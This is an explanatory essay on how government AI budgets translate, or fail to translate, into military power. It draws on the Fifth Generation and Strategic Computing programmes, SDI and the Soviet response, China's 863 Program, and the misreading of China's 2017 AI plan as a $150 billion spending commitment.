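# State spending on AI and military competition: China's plans, rivals' responses and what the money buys

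## How state spending on AI can become military power

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that recognise images, write software, make plans and do other work that once needed a person. Companies build most of these systems, but governments pay for part of the research, chips and data centres, often citing national security. For 2027, the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) asked Congress for extra money for AI, drones and missile defence, according to the Congressional Research Service. China's Ministry of Finance, in its *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), promised support for integrated circuits, aerospace and AI-driven robots, and named greater self-reliance in technology as a goal.

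Officials in each country study the other's spending announcements for signs of future military strength. The announcements can mislead them, because the sum may not be state money, and even state money that is spent adds to military strength only if it produces something armed forces can use.

### What an announced sum measures

When a government announces a "$100 billion AI plan", the figure could refer to any of five quantities. Only in the last case has the treasury paid out $100 billion.

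| Kind of figure | What the invented $100 billion means | What the state has put up |
|---|---|---|
| Output target | Planners hope firms will sell $100 billion of AI products a year by 2030 | Nothing: customers would pay |
| Investment projection | Officials expect all investors, public and private, to put in $100 billion over five years | The state's share only, say $20 billion |
| Budget request | The executive asks the legislature for $100 billion | Nothing until the legislature votes |
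| Appropriation | The legislature makes $100 billion legally available | Up to $100 billion, perhaps over several years |
| Outlay | Agencies have paid $100 billion to suppliers and staff | $100 billion |

A foreign analyst who takes the investment projection for state money overstates the state's effort fivefold.

American budget law has a further stage, obligation, between appropriation and outlay. An appropriation gives an agency what the Congressional Budget Office calls budget authority. When the agency signs a contract, it takes on an obligation, which is a legally binding commitment. The outlay comes when it pays the bill. Money that the agency doesn't commit within the permitted time lapses. Congress also passes a yearly defence authorisation act, and the news reports its total too, but for most programmes that act only sets the terms, and an appropriation provides the funding.

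Governments can take years to pay out money that legislatures have approved. Congress allocated the Pentagon $127 billion in extra Ukraine-related funds between 2022 and 2025, of which the Pentagon had disbursed $65.1 billion by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that estimates military spending worldwide. The same money can also appear in the headline totals for two different years. In July 2025 Congress gave national defence $156.2 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority, outside the annual appropriations. The money was for fiscal 2025, and the Pentagon may commit it until the end of fiscal 2029. But the Pentagon counted $113.3 billion of it in its request for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

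In China, budget requests are approved quickly. The finance ministry presented the 2026 budget on 5 March and the legislature approved it on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *Report on China's central and local budgets* (2026). Reported defence spending also stays close to plan. The ministry put central defence spending for 2025 at 100% of the budgeted figure, compared with 97.4% for science and technology and 77.7% for stockpiles of grain, edible oils and other materials.

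Outside readers will have more trouble with the money that the best-known Chinese totals leave out. MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, notes that the central budget covers most defence spending, but local governments pay for a much larger share of technology and industry. The ministry publishes no spending targets by category for the central and local budgets combined. China also has three budgets besides the main one. Under one of them, the state plans to raise 800 billion yuan in 2026 from very long-term bonds for major national strategies and "security capacity-building in key areas", and none of that money appears under defence.

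Guidance funds are even harder to place in the table. A guidance fund is a Chinese state-backed investment fund that seeks to attract outside capital to favoured industries. A ministry or a city puts in the first share, and the fund's managers seek the rest from banks, state companies and private investors. The announced size is therefore closer to an investment projection than to an appropriation, and it does not show how much the fund actually raised. The state's own share also differs from ordinary spending because the state can recover it. Central spending from the budget for state-owned companies fell by 16.6% in 2025, and China's Ministry of Finance attributes the fall mainly to the redemption of some government investment fund capital.

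### Why governments say they must pay

The simplest security argument for state spending on AI is that armed forces need things nobody else will buy, such as drones that keep flying under jamming. Households cannot buy national defence individually, so the state has to pay for it. Critics mostly accept this but object to the amount. A real need for some military AI does not settle how much to buy, and the services, ministries and contractors that describe the threat often have budgets that grow with it.

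Much AI spending goes to civilian firms, and governments need a less direct argument to justify it on military grounds. They argue that AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, the chips that train a translation program can also train one that sorts satellite photographs. Private investors consider their profit but not the benefit to the army, so without subsidies firms may build less than the country needs. The usual reply is that nearly everything has a military use, including trucks, wheat and weather forecasts, so dual use is no particular reason to subsidise AI. Economists add that where customers already pay well for computing, firms might have built the data centre anyway, in which case the subsidy only replaces private money.

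China has made dual use a policy, called military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology, firms and laboratories serve the armed forces as well. The policy came partly out of weakness, because state-owned arms companies had long had protected monopolies and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, bought little from private business. Chinese planners also studied how the Pentagon worked with American technology companies. Declaring such a policy gives foreign governments a reason to count any Chinese chip plant as a military asset, whether or not the PLA ever uses its chips.

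The remaining argument concerns dependence on foreign suppliers. A country that buys its chips or minerals abroad can lose them in a crisis, and a rival can threaten in peacetime to cut them off. Both governments reason this way. Beijing wants industrial chains that are "more self-supporting and risk-resilient". The Department of War would put about $48.7 billion of the reconciliation money it seeks for 2027 towards critical minerals.

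Economists object that making everything at home costs more and often yields a worse product, while stockpiling and buying from several friendly suppliers give much of the same protection for less money. This objection is weaker for advanced chips, because only a handful of factories can make them and stockpiled chips soon go out of date. Another objection is that trade gives each side something to lose by fighting, so a country that stops depending on its rival's goods gives the rival one less reason to expect peace.

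### From money to effect in war

Conversion is the process of turning money into military effect. For AI, the money buys chips and electric power, which developers use to build models. The models go into weapons or software, which trained units then use to some effect in war.

Getting from a budget to a contract can take months. The American fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025 without a budget, which led to a 42-day government shutdown. A stopgap law then funded the Pentagon at roughly the previous year's level and barred it from using that money to start research programmes or raise production rates. Full-year funding for most of the department arrived on 3 February 2026, four months late. Once the contracts are signed, the buyer needs chips, a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, and a delay in any one of these leaves the rest idle.

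Engineers use the chips to train models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data. They also need data suited to the task. A model trained on internet text can become a good writing assistant, but it will not learn to identify a submarine by its sound. Most large data centres also serve civilian customers, so a country's computing capacity is an upper limit on what its armed forces could use and a poor guide to what they actually use.

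A model is useless to an army until somebody builds it into a drone or a command system, connects it to secure networks and tests it against people trying to fool it. Military software projects often fail at around this stage. In April 2026, for example, the US Space Force cancelled its contract for the ground-control system of the newest GPS satellites, a project begun in 2010.

Troops then have to learn to use the equipment, including when to distrust it. They need spare parts, repair crews, tactics, and commanders who have practised with the system before they rely on it. Its effect in war also depends on the enemy, who may jam it, copy it or find a way round it. If both sides have the same equipment, neither may gain much.

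As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps in the chain kept 70% of the value that entered it, about 17% would be left at the end (0.7 to the fifth power). Real programmes lose value less evenly, and some cheap weapons produce a lot of military power for the money. Russia has moved towards buying large numbers of cheaper weapons for its war in Ukraine, and SIPRI notes that its growing use of drones has partly made up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. Judging military effect by the size of a budget can therefore lead to overestimates or underestimates.

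Spending is the part of this process that foreigners can see. A finance ministry publishes its budget every spring, but a trained unit's performance with a new AI system may stay secret until a war.

### Why rivals respond before they see results

The best-known account of what happens next is the security dilemma, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). When one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and arms in reply. No authority above states can guarantee their safety, so each must prepare for what the others could do. Both can end up poorer and no safer even if neither wants a war.

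Official statements from 2026 fit the pattern. In a clip from CCTV+'s *China-Defense Spending Arrangement* (2026), a PLA spokesman justified the new Chinese budget by the need "to defend national sovereignty, security and development interests". American strategy documents present US spending as a way to deter China, but the state-run China Daily told readers in *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* that a large proportion of the US military budget would go towards use against China.

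Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike. A state then has to fear even a peaceful neighbour's purchases, and has reason to strike first. When defence has the advantage and looks different from attack, a state can protect itself without alarming others. Cooperation also becomes more likely when being cheated does little harm and each side expects the other to cooperate. AI spending is hard for observers to classify as offensive or defensive, since the same data centre can support missile defence or the planning of an attack. It is much less clear whether AI will favour attackers.

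A well-known limit of this account is that it assumes both states mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants its neighbour's territory, the neighbour is right to be afraid, and holding back invites an attack. An observer can seldom tell from a budget which of the two situations applies.

### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who had driven ambulances in the First World War, put the process of mutual arming into mathematics. In his model a state's military spending x changes over time according to

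dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where y is the rival's spending. The number k measures how strongly the state reacts to the rival. The number a measures the drag of its own spending, since taxes hurt and other needs press. The last term, g, stands for grievance or ambition, the push to arm that would exist even if the rival spent nothing. The rival follows the same equation with x and y exchanged.

Now let each state believe that the other spends m times what it really spends. The reaction term becomes kmy. If the two states are alike, they end up spending the same amount, and at that level nothing changes any more: kmx − ax + g = 0. Solving for x gives the equilibrium

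x = g/(a − km)

With a = 1, k = 0.4, g = 10 and time in years, two states that estimate each other's spending correctly (m = 1) each settle at 10/0.6, or about 16.7. If each thinks the other spends twice what it does (m = 2), they each settle at 10/0.2, or 50. At m = 2.5 the reaction cancels the drag, so there is no equilibrium. Once the two states spend equally, both budgets grow by 10 a year for as long as the mistake lasts.

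Both budgets rise even if only one government is mistaken. If only the first state doubles its estimate of its rival's spending, its own budget settles at 26.5 and the rival's at 20.6. If both states start at 16.7 and begin to make this error, their budgets reach about 38 after five years and eventually settle at 50.

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and they overstate what a single misread AI plan could do, because m applies to the rival's whole military effort. Suppose AI makes up a tenth of that effort and each government overstates that tenth fivefold, as in the invented $100 billion plan. Then m is 1.4 and spending settles at 22.7 instead of 16.7, a rise of more than a third, even though each government misjudged only a tenth of the other's effort.

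The model has a mixed record with real arms races. Richardson's main example was the period from 1909 to 1913, when the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary grew almost exactly as the equation predicts, but that fit rested on only four yearly increases. Later statistical work has found some support for the model in the case of India and Pakistan, but studies of the United States and the Soviet Union often found that each side's budget followed its own previous budget more closely than it followed the rival's. Two budgets can also rise together for a common reason, such as economic growth, without either side reacting to the other. The equation is not reliable enough to forecast Chinese or American spending, but it does show how an error about a rival can reinforce itself.

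### The size of the two budgets

Totals for China's military spending differ depending on what they include. The central defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, up 7%, or about $277 billion at the exchange rate that China Daily used. Local defence spending brings the national figure to 1.94 trillion yuan. SIPRI, which counts items that the official budget omits, estimated China's military spending in 2025 at $336 billion, about a third above that year's official figure.

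The US Congress appropriated $839.2 billion for fiscal 2026 in the main defence appropriations act. The authorisation act for the same year has a larger total, $890.6 billion according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), partly because it also covers military construction and nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. The Pentagon's 2027 request starts from a third figure, $1.01 trillion, which is roughly the main act plus military construction and all the reconciliation money that went to the department. The request is for $1.45 trillion, of which $350 billion depends on another reconciliation bill. By SIPRI's common measure, the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times the year before.

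An AI programme of $1 billion is negligible beside these totals, but $100 billion actually spent in a single year would equal more than a third of China's official defence budget. The same three questions therefore apply to every programme, from the computing projects of the 1980s to the Pentagon's request for 2027: what the government announced and on what grounds, how its rivals interpreted the announcement, and what the money bought.

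## Two programmes of the 1980s and how rivals answered them

In the early 1980s Japan announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, and the United States announced research on defences against nuclear missiles. Each announcement led other governments to fund programmes in response within two or three years. Both programmes ended in the early 1990s, so historians can compare rivals' fears with the results of the spending.

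### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry unveiled the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in the autumn of 1981 and began work in 1982. The ministry's motive was economic. It wanted Japanese firms, which had mostly followed American computer designs, to lead the next stage. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, did the research with engineers from Japanese computer manufacturers.

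The central function of the new machines would be logical inference, according to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*. Inference means deriving new facts from stored facts and rules. For example, a computer given the rules that every ferry is a ship and every ship needs a port, and the fact that the Aurora is a ferry, can work out in two steps that the Aurora needs a port. ICOT's programmers would use logic programming, in which they state facts and rules and the machine searches for the answer. Useful systems would need enormous numbers of inference steps, so ICOT planned to spread the search over many processors working in parallel.

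A search through rules is hard to divide among processors because it branches unpredictably. The machine has to divide the work while it is running, whereas in a weather calculation the programmer can give each processor one patch of the map before the program starts. *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman's history of the American programme that followed, reports that Robert Kahn described this obstacle in May 1983, when he directed computing research at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research.

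The Japanese project cost 54.15 billion yen and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Ishikawa converts the sum to $417 million, or about $38 million a year over eleven years. At the 1982 exchange rate, the total would have been nearer $217 million. The government divided the work into three stages and let the budget depend on results rather than committing the whole amount at the start, according to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT's own account.

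ICOT built five models of a "parallel inference machine", the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. ICOT described them as the fastest symbol-processing computers in existence, but few companies wanted them. Ordinary computers had become much faster and could run similar software without special hardware. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

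### The alarm abroad

The best-known warning about the project was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They had visited Japan and argued that it was about to dominate a technology invented in the United States. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a committee of the House of Representatives and suggested that DARPA, which had long funded his research, was one of the institutions that could respond. Many computer scientists called him "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously.

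The officials who asked Congress for the money were less worried. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Kahn both went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had taken the wrong technical path. Cooper thought the project's main purpose was machine translation. He still used the Japanese threat to argue for the money, and later admitted it: "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." Roland and Shiman report that he went to Japan partly to collect material for this argument.

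Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, justified the programme by competition with Japan. He warned that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. By his May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the outside threat, although the proposed research was largely the same. Cooper had meanwhile pressed Kahn to add military uses, because he did not expect generals or legislators to pay for faster chips alone.

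By then Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and should ask for substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the law funding the Strategic Computing Initiative on 8 December 1983, about two years after Japan unveiled its project. Over the next decade DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the initiative, more than twice the cost of the Fifth Generation, though the American programme covered a wider field. Japan never gained the fivefold lead that Kahn had feared.

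American companies also formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which spent $300 million over eight years. Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983, with about £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, whose first phase was worth about 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it from the participating companies. Both European programmes were mainly attempts to keep the region's firms competitive with American and Japanese ones.

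### Planned and actual money

In October 1983, DARPA planned to spend about $600 million on the first phase of a ten-year programme, but Congress and the Pentagon provided less. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Roland and Shiman.

| Fiscal year | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Over these four years the programme received about three-quarters of what DARPA had planned. The 1985 shortfall arose mostly because the Pentagon moved some work, including research on radiation-resistant chips, to the new missile-defence programme. Then Congress cut military research, and in December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic cuts to reduce the deficit. Reagan exempted missile defence, so other military research lost more. DARPA also had new leaders, who preferred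 anti-tank weapons and an aircraft that would fly to the edge of space.

None of these reasons had much to do with Japan. The Fifth Generation project was still running when the American response to it lost its funding. A foreign government that had taken the 1983 American plan as a firm commitment would have overestimated the programme.

### What the three military applications achieved

DARPA chose one application for each of the three main services. The army would get a self-driving vehicle, the air force a computerised assistant for fighter pilots, and the navy a system for managing battles at sea.

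DARPA planned for the autonomous land vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back. It estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, when ordinary machines of the time managed 30 to 40 million. New parallel computers were supposed to fill the gap, but DARPA started the vehicle and the research it depended on at the same time. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the vehicle contract in August 1984, while some of the university and industry groups that were to supply the vision software had no contracts until 1986.

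Martin Marietta also had to give public demonstrations on a fixed schedule, so it bought components that already worked. In May 1985 its vehicle, a white box on eight wheels about three metres high, followed a paved road for a kilometre at walking pace. In the summer of 1987 it drove cross-country on a route it chose itself, avoiding gullies and bushes. By November it averaged 14 km/h on roads and could steer around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

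These were real advances, but the army had never asked for such a vehicle and showed little interest. One officer complained that it was too big, too slow and too white to survive on a battlefield. Takeo Kanade, a researcher on a review panel that visited in November 1987, criticised the project as "too much demo-driven". DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

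A cheaper vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University outlasted it. Researchers there had put computers and cameras in a van to test risky software slowly and without an audience. One of its successors, built on an army truck, later drove at up to 100 km/h on a highway. It used neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and the forerunners of today's AI models. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted this technology.

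The pilot's associate was meant to watch an aircraft's systems, plan routes and suggest tactics fast enough to be useful in combat. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, and awarded them a total of $22 million. The companies paid half the cost themselves, hoping for an advantage in the contest to build the next American fighter. The associate reached simulator trials, but no fighter entered service with the complete system. However, pilots tested one component in F-16s, a Texas Instruments speech recogniser with a 200-word vocabulary.

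Naval battle management did best. In 1986 DARPA and the navy installed a system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii that tracked the readiness of ships and suggested which to send on a mission. By 1987 the fleet used it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes work that took the staff about 15 hours. A second system went to sea on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, where officers found it useful although it could not keep up with events. Secrecy slowed its development because the Carnegie Mellon researchers who wrote the software had no security clearances. The navy removed the classified data before returning each version, so the researchers had to guess what information their program would handle.

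The vehicle and the naval systems differed mostly in how well the research was turned into something the military could use. The navy wanted its systems, helped to pay for them and let its own staff test early versions. The technical task was also easier, since a staff officer can check a computer's suggestion before acting on it, while a vehicle has to recognise a ditch by itself.

In the autumn of 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He believed that AI lacked basic ideas that more money would not supply, and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and developing fast parallel computers became the core of what remained. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the promised machine intelligence, although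 it produced some remarkable technical successes.

Bowen judges Strategic Computing more harshly, by comparing it with what else the money could have bought. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of their history, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support, while the programme spent huge sums on AI. The comparison benefits from hindsight, since nobody in 1983 could have picked out the web as the thing to fund. Strategic Computing also paid to connect more researchers to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

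### The missile shield and Moscow's reply

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced research into defences that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" to its critics. For its first budget of $2 billion, the Pentagon combined $1.6 billion of missile-defence research that various agencies were already doing with $400 million of new money. An observer who counted the whole budget as new would have overstated the increase fivefold.

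Soviet leaders immediately accused Washington of trying to make a first strike possible. A missile defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American one. American intelligence analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet missile defences in a 1983 estimate. The result was a severe security dilemma, in which each side saw the other's defences as part of an attack.

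For years, most of the literature on SDI relied on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Better evidence about the Soviet response comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses these papers to reconstruct what the Soviet government decided.

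The Soviet government at first decided very little in response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The commission that oversaw military industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything that could be linked to SDI. A panel of scientists and officials under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other beam weapons and judged that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

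The Soviet defence industry was more enthusiastic. It pointed to SDI when asking for money, much as DARPA had pointed to Japan, and on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages, one for ground-based defences and one for space-based weapons. The aim was to have the technology for a Soviet shield ready by 1995, without a commitment to deploy it. Most of the larger projects were older than SDI. The space package also included the Mir space station and almost every other Soviet satellite and launcher project, which Podvig thinks was a way to secure their funding.

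Soviet engineers had been working on a space-based laser called Skif since 1976 without producing any hardware. In 1985 the government ordered them to launch something by 1986, so they prepared a mock-up with little working equipment. By early 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted an arms agreement, so officials removed every experiment that might look like a weapons test. The spacecraft was launched on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. By September, work on its successor had stopped.

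Soviet planners found a cheaper answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan refused to limit SDI, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield. In the summer of 1987 the leadership approved the resulting programmes, which relied mostly on proven technology. A missile is easiest to hit while its engines are burning, so faster-burning engines would give the defender less time. Rotating the missile would spread a laser's heat over its surface. Another design would give a heavy missile eight second stages instead of one, to present the defence with many targets early in the flight. Anti-satellite weapons would attack the parts of the shield in orbit.

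The Soviet government never put most of these measures into service, because they were plans in case the United States deployed a shield or arms talks failed. Knowing that they were available helped Soviet leaders to stop insisting on limits to SDI. Later in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. A few projects outlasted the Soviet Union. One was a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences, which Soviet engineers tested twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 as part of its response to a later American missile-defence system.

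### Did SDI ruin the Soviet economy?

A popular account of the end of the Cold War holds that SDI forced the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford. Podvig cites Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) as an example. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, takes a milder view. According to the introduction to him in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he always felt the programme had played some role in ending the Cold War and in the Soviet collapse.

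Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it added substantially to the burden of military spending. Few of the projects in the 1985 packages were new, most never got beyond paper, and those that did were among the cheapest. The timing also counts against the theory, because Soviet officials began to argue seriously about moving resources from the military to the civilian economy in about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI.

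Podvig gives no total in roubles for the Soviet reply, and infers its low cost from the age and progress of the individual projects. Part of the saving also came from diplomacy, because without arms agreements the defence industry would probably have pushed more of its plans into production. Programme documents also cannot settle whether fear of a future arms race influenced Gorbachev. Still, if SDI had led to ruinous spending, there should be large new Soviet projects that it caused, and the Kataev papers contain very few.

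The United States spent roughly $30 billion on SDI by 1993, when the Clinton administration closed the programme's office and turned to more modest defences. Podvig (2013) judges that SDI never produced anything close to a workable defence, and it encouraged the Soviet Union to develop better missiles, although its supporters had expected the opposite.

### China's 863 Program

SDI also prompted a response from China, which Reagan had not been addressing. On 3 March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists, with backgrounds in nuclear weapons, satellites, radio tracking and optics, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. They worried that China would fall behind as other countries spent heavily on advanced technology. Deng approved their proposal within two days, and it became known as the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter.

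China's programme did not try to build a shield but spread its money over seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. The government set aside 10 billion yuan, about 5% of all its spending in 1986, but paid it out slowly. State funding came to around 11 billion yuan over three five-year plans, or about 0.7 billion a year, less than 0.4% of the 1986 budget.

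The results took even longer. The programme supported early work on the Shenzhou spacecraft, which first carried an astronaut in 2003, seventeen years after the letter. It also contributed to the Loongson processors and the Tianhe supercomputers. In 2011 American counterintelligence officials said it funded and guided efforts to obtain US technology secretly. The government merged it into a larger research programme in 2016. Its later products show that a modest reply can matter more than the announcement that provoked it, although nobody can say how much of this progress the programme caused, because China's economy also grew so much over those thirty years.

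### How long reactions and verdicts took

| Programme | Announced | First funded reply abroad | Settled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Autumn 1981 | US Strategic Computing, December 1983: 2 years | Project ends with little commercial use, 1992: about 11 years |
| Strategic Computing | April 1983 | No known counter-programme | Land vehicle cancelled, 1988: 5 years; programme ends, 1993: 10 years |
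| SDI | March 1983 | Soviet research packages, July 1985: 2 years 4 months; China's 863 Program, March 1986: 3 years | SDI office closes, 1993: 10 years |

Rivals committed money long before anyone could know whether the programme they were answering would work. Better information might not have stopped them. Cooper had judged the Japanese threat small before Congress voted, and Velikhov's panel doubted American beam weapons. The American and Soviet governments went ahead anyway because agencies and industries at home wanted the work.

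The verdicts in the table concern the technology. Judging how rivals had reacted took much longer because it depended on private papers and interviews. Roland and Shiman published their history in 2002, almost two decades after Cooper's campaign in Congress, and researchers gained access to the Kataev papers only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Where the comparison with today fails

Japan was an American ally with American troops stationed on its soil. Americans feared that Japan would take over a market, and perhaps that their weapons would come to depend on Japanese chips, but no one expected a war between the two countries. The US National Science Foundation paid for American researchers to work at ICOT, and the first to receive such a grant spent a year there and later wrote the *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). China and the United States each plan for a possible war with the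 other, and neither would give the other's researchers that kind of access to its leading AI projects. Foreign estimates of a programme's progress are therefore likely to be less accurate now than they were in the 1980s. The Soviet response to SDI is a closer parallel because it also involved military rivals. But SDI threatened one specific Soviet capability, retaliation after a nuclear attack, and engineers could work out how to defeat the system. An AI programme with many possible uses gives a rival no such clear target.

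Private companies also spend far more on AI now than they did in the 1980s. An IBM official told Schwartz then that the firm had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers, but that money went into ordinary computing. Much of the most ambitious AI research depended on a few government offices, and when DARPA cut its budget, whole projects stopped. The largest American technology companies now each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for paying customers, so a cut in government spending would slow the military use of AI much more than the development of AI itself.

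## China's 2017 AI plan and the spending it was thought to announce

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Within two years, people in Washington were saying that the Chinese government would invest $150 billion in AI, or that it would soon be spending $70 billion a year. The first number was a sales target for companies. The second came from an American general, who did not publicly explain how she reached it. Researchers who later examined Chinese budget documents estimated government AI spending at a few billion dollars for 2018, with a wide margin of error.

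### What the State Council announced

The State Council justifies the plan on both economic and security grounds. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and argues that other major countries are developing it to protect their own security. It wants AI to "elevate national defense strength" and asks civilian and military researchers to exchange results, in line with military-civil fusion. Most of the plan's goals, however, are civilian and concern factories, hospitals, farms and cities. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) judged that economic benefit was the main immediate motive.

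Chinese planners were also responding to the United States. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Two professors who advised on the plan called the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The Obama administration published three reports on AI soon afterwards, and some analysts noticed similarities between them and the Chinese plan. Ding thinks American strategy may have served as a template for the plan, but warns that Americans easily assume others interpret events as they do.

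The State Council set targets for three years, in yuan:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the leading countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some fields | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Be the main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

At the exchange rate of the time, 1 trillion yuan was about $150 billion. The translators call the measure the "scale" of the industry. Ding prefers "gross output", the total value of what the industry's firms sell, both to final customers and to other firms. If a company sells AI chips for 100 yuan to a camera maker, which sells the finished camera for 300 yuan, gross output is 400 yuan, although the final customer has paid only 300. The measure therefore exceeds what buyers outside the industry spend, and it includes state money only if a government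 agency is the customer.

The targets were ambitious. A market research firm that Ding cites put the industry's output at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the 2020 target required a tenfold increase in three years. In DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, a later collection on the plan, the editors suggest that the plan's drafters might admit the targets were educated guesses.

The State Council left most of the work to others. According to Oxford Analytica's *China's AI plan lays foundation for long-term strength*, national AI plans did little to allocate resources, but lower officials learned from them that Beijing would reward AI projects. By April 2018, 18 provinces and cities had written their own plans, with a combined 2020 output target of 400 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the national target for the core industry. Either local officials used a broader definition of AI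 or they were promising more than Beijing expected the country to produce.

### How a sales target became a spending plan

Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), published the day after the plan, correctly describes the 1 trillion yuan target as annual revenue. Other writers treated it as government spending. Zero Tech Blog's *China thinks it can build better AI than Google* (2017), which preserves a news item from the same month, opens by saying that China is willing to "bet $150 billion" on AI. Its next sentence gives the same sum as the size of the industry China hoped to create.

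Commentators also mistook the earlier targets for spending. Young Australians in International Affairs (2018) wrote that the plan would "allocate" 150 billion yuan to AI funding by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025. The same article put global AI spending for 2018 at $19.1 billion, less than the $22 billion it attributed to the Chinese plan. *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence*, a summary of a March 2019 panel published by the American think tank Brookings, said that China "has committed to investing $150 billion" to become a leader in AI.

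The confusion is understandable, because China was also investing in AI. Data Center Dynamics' *China announces major AI plans, hopes to become world leader by 2030* reported the $150 billion industry target together with a separate "multibillion-dollar" state investment programme, which two academics had described to the New York Times. Private money was plentiful too, with Chinese start-ups receiving 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, against 38% for American ones, according to The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019). The Chinese government had never published a total for its own AI investment, so the output target was the only large official number available.

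Even if the $150 billion had been government money, it would have come to only about $11.5 billion a year over the thirteen years to 2030.

### The general's $70 billion

At a breakfast in Washington on 26 July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the head of intelligence on the US Air Force's staff, described China's 2030 goal as an industry "boasting [$]150 billion in cash", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She then estimated China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion in 2017 and at least $70 billion by 2020. Spending would have had to grow by about 80% a year for three years to reach that level.

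Total spending on AI systems could include a bank's purchase of fraud-detection software or a shop's face-recognition cameras. Acharya and Arnold (2019) point out in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* that Jamieson mentioned neither government money nor research. But she invited a comparison with her own side's budget: "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending".

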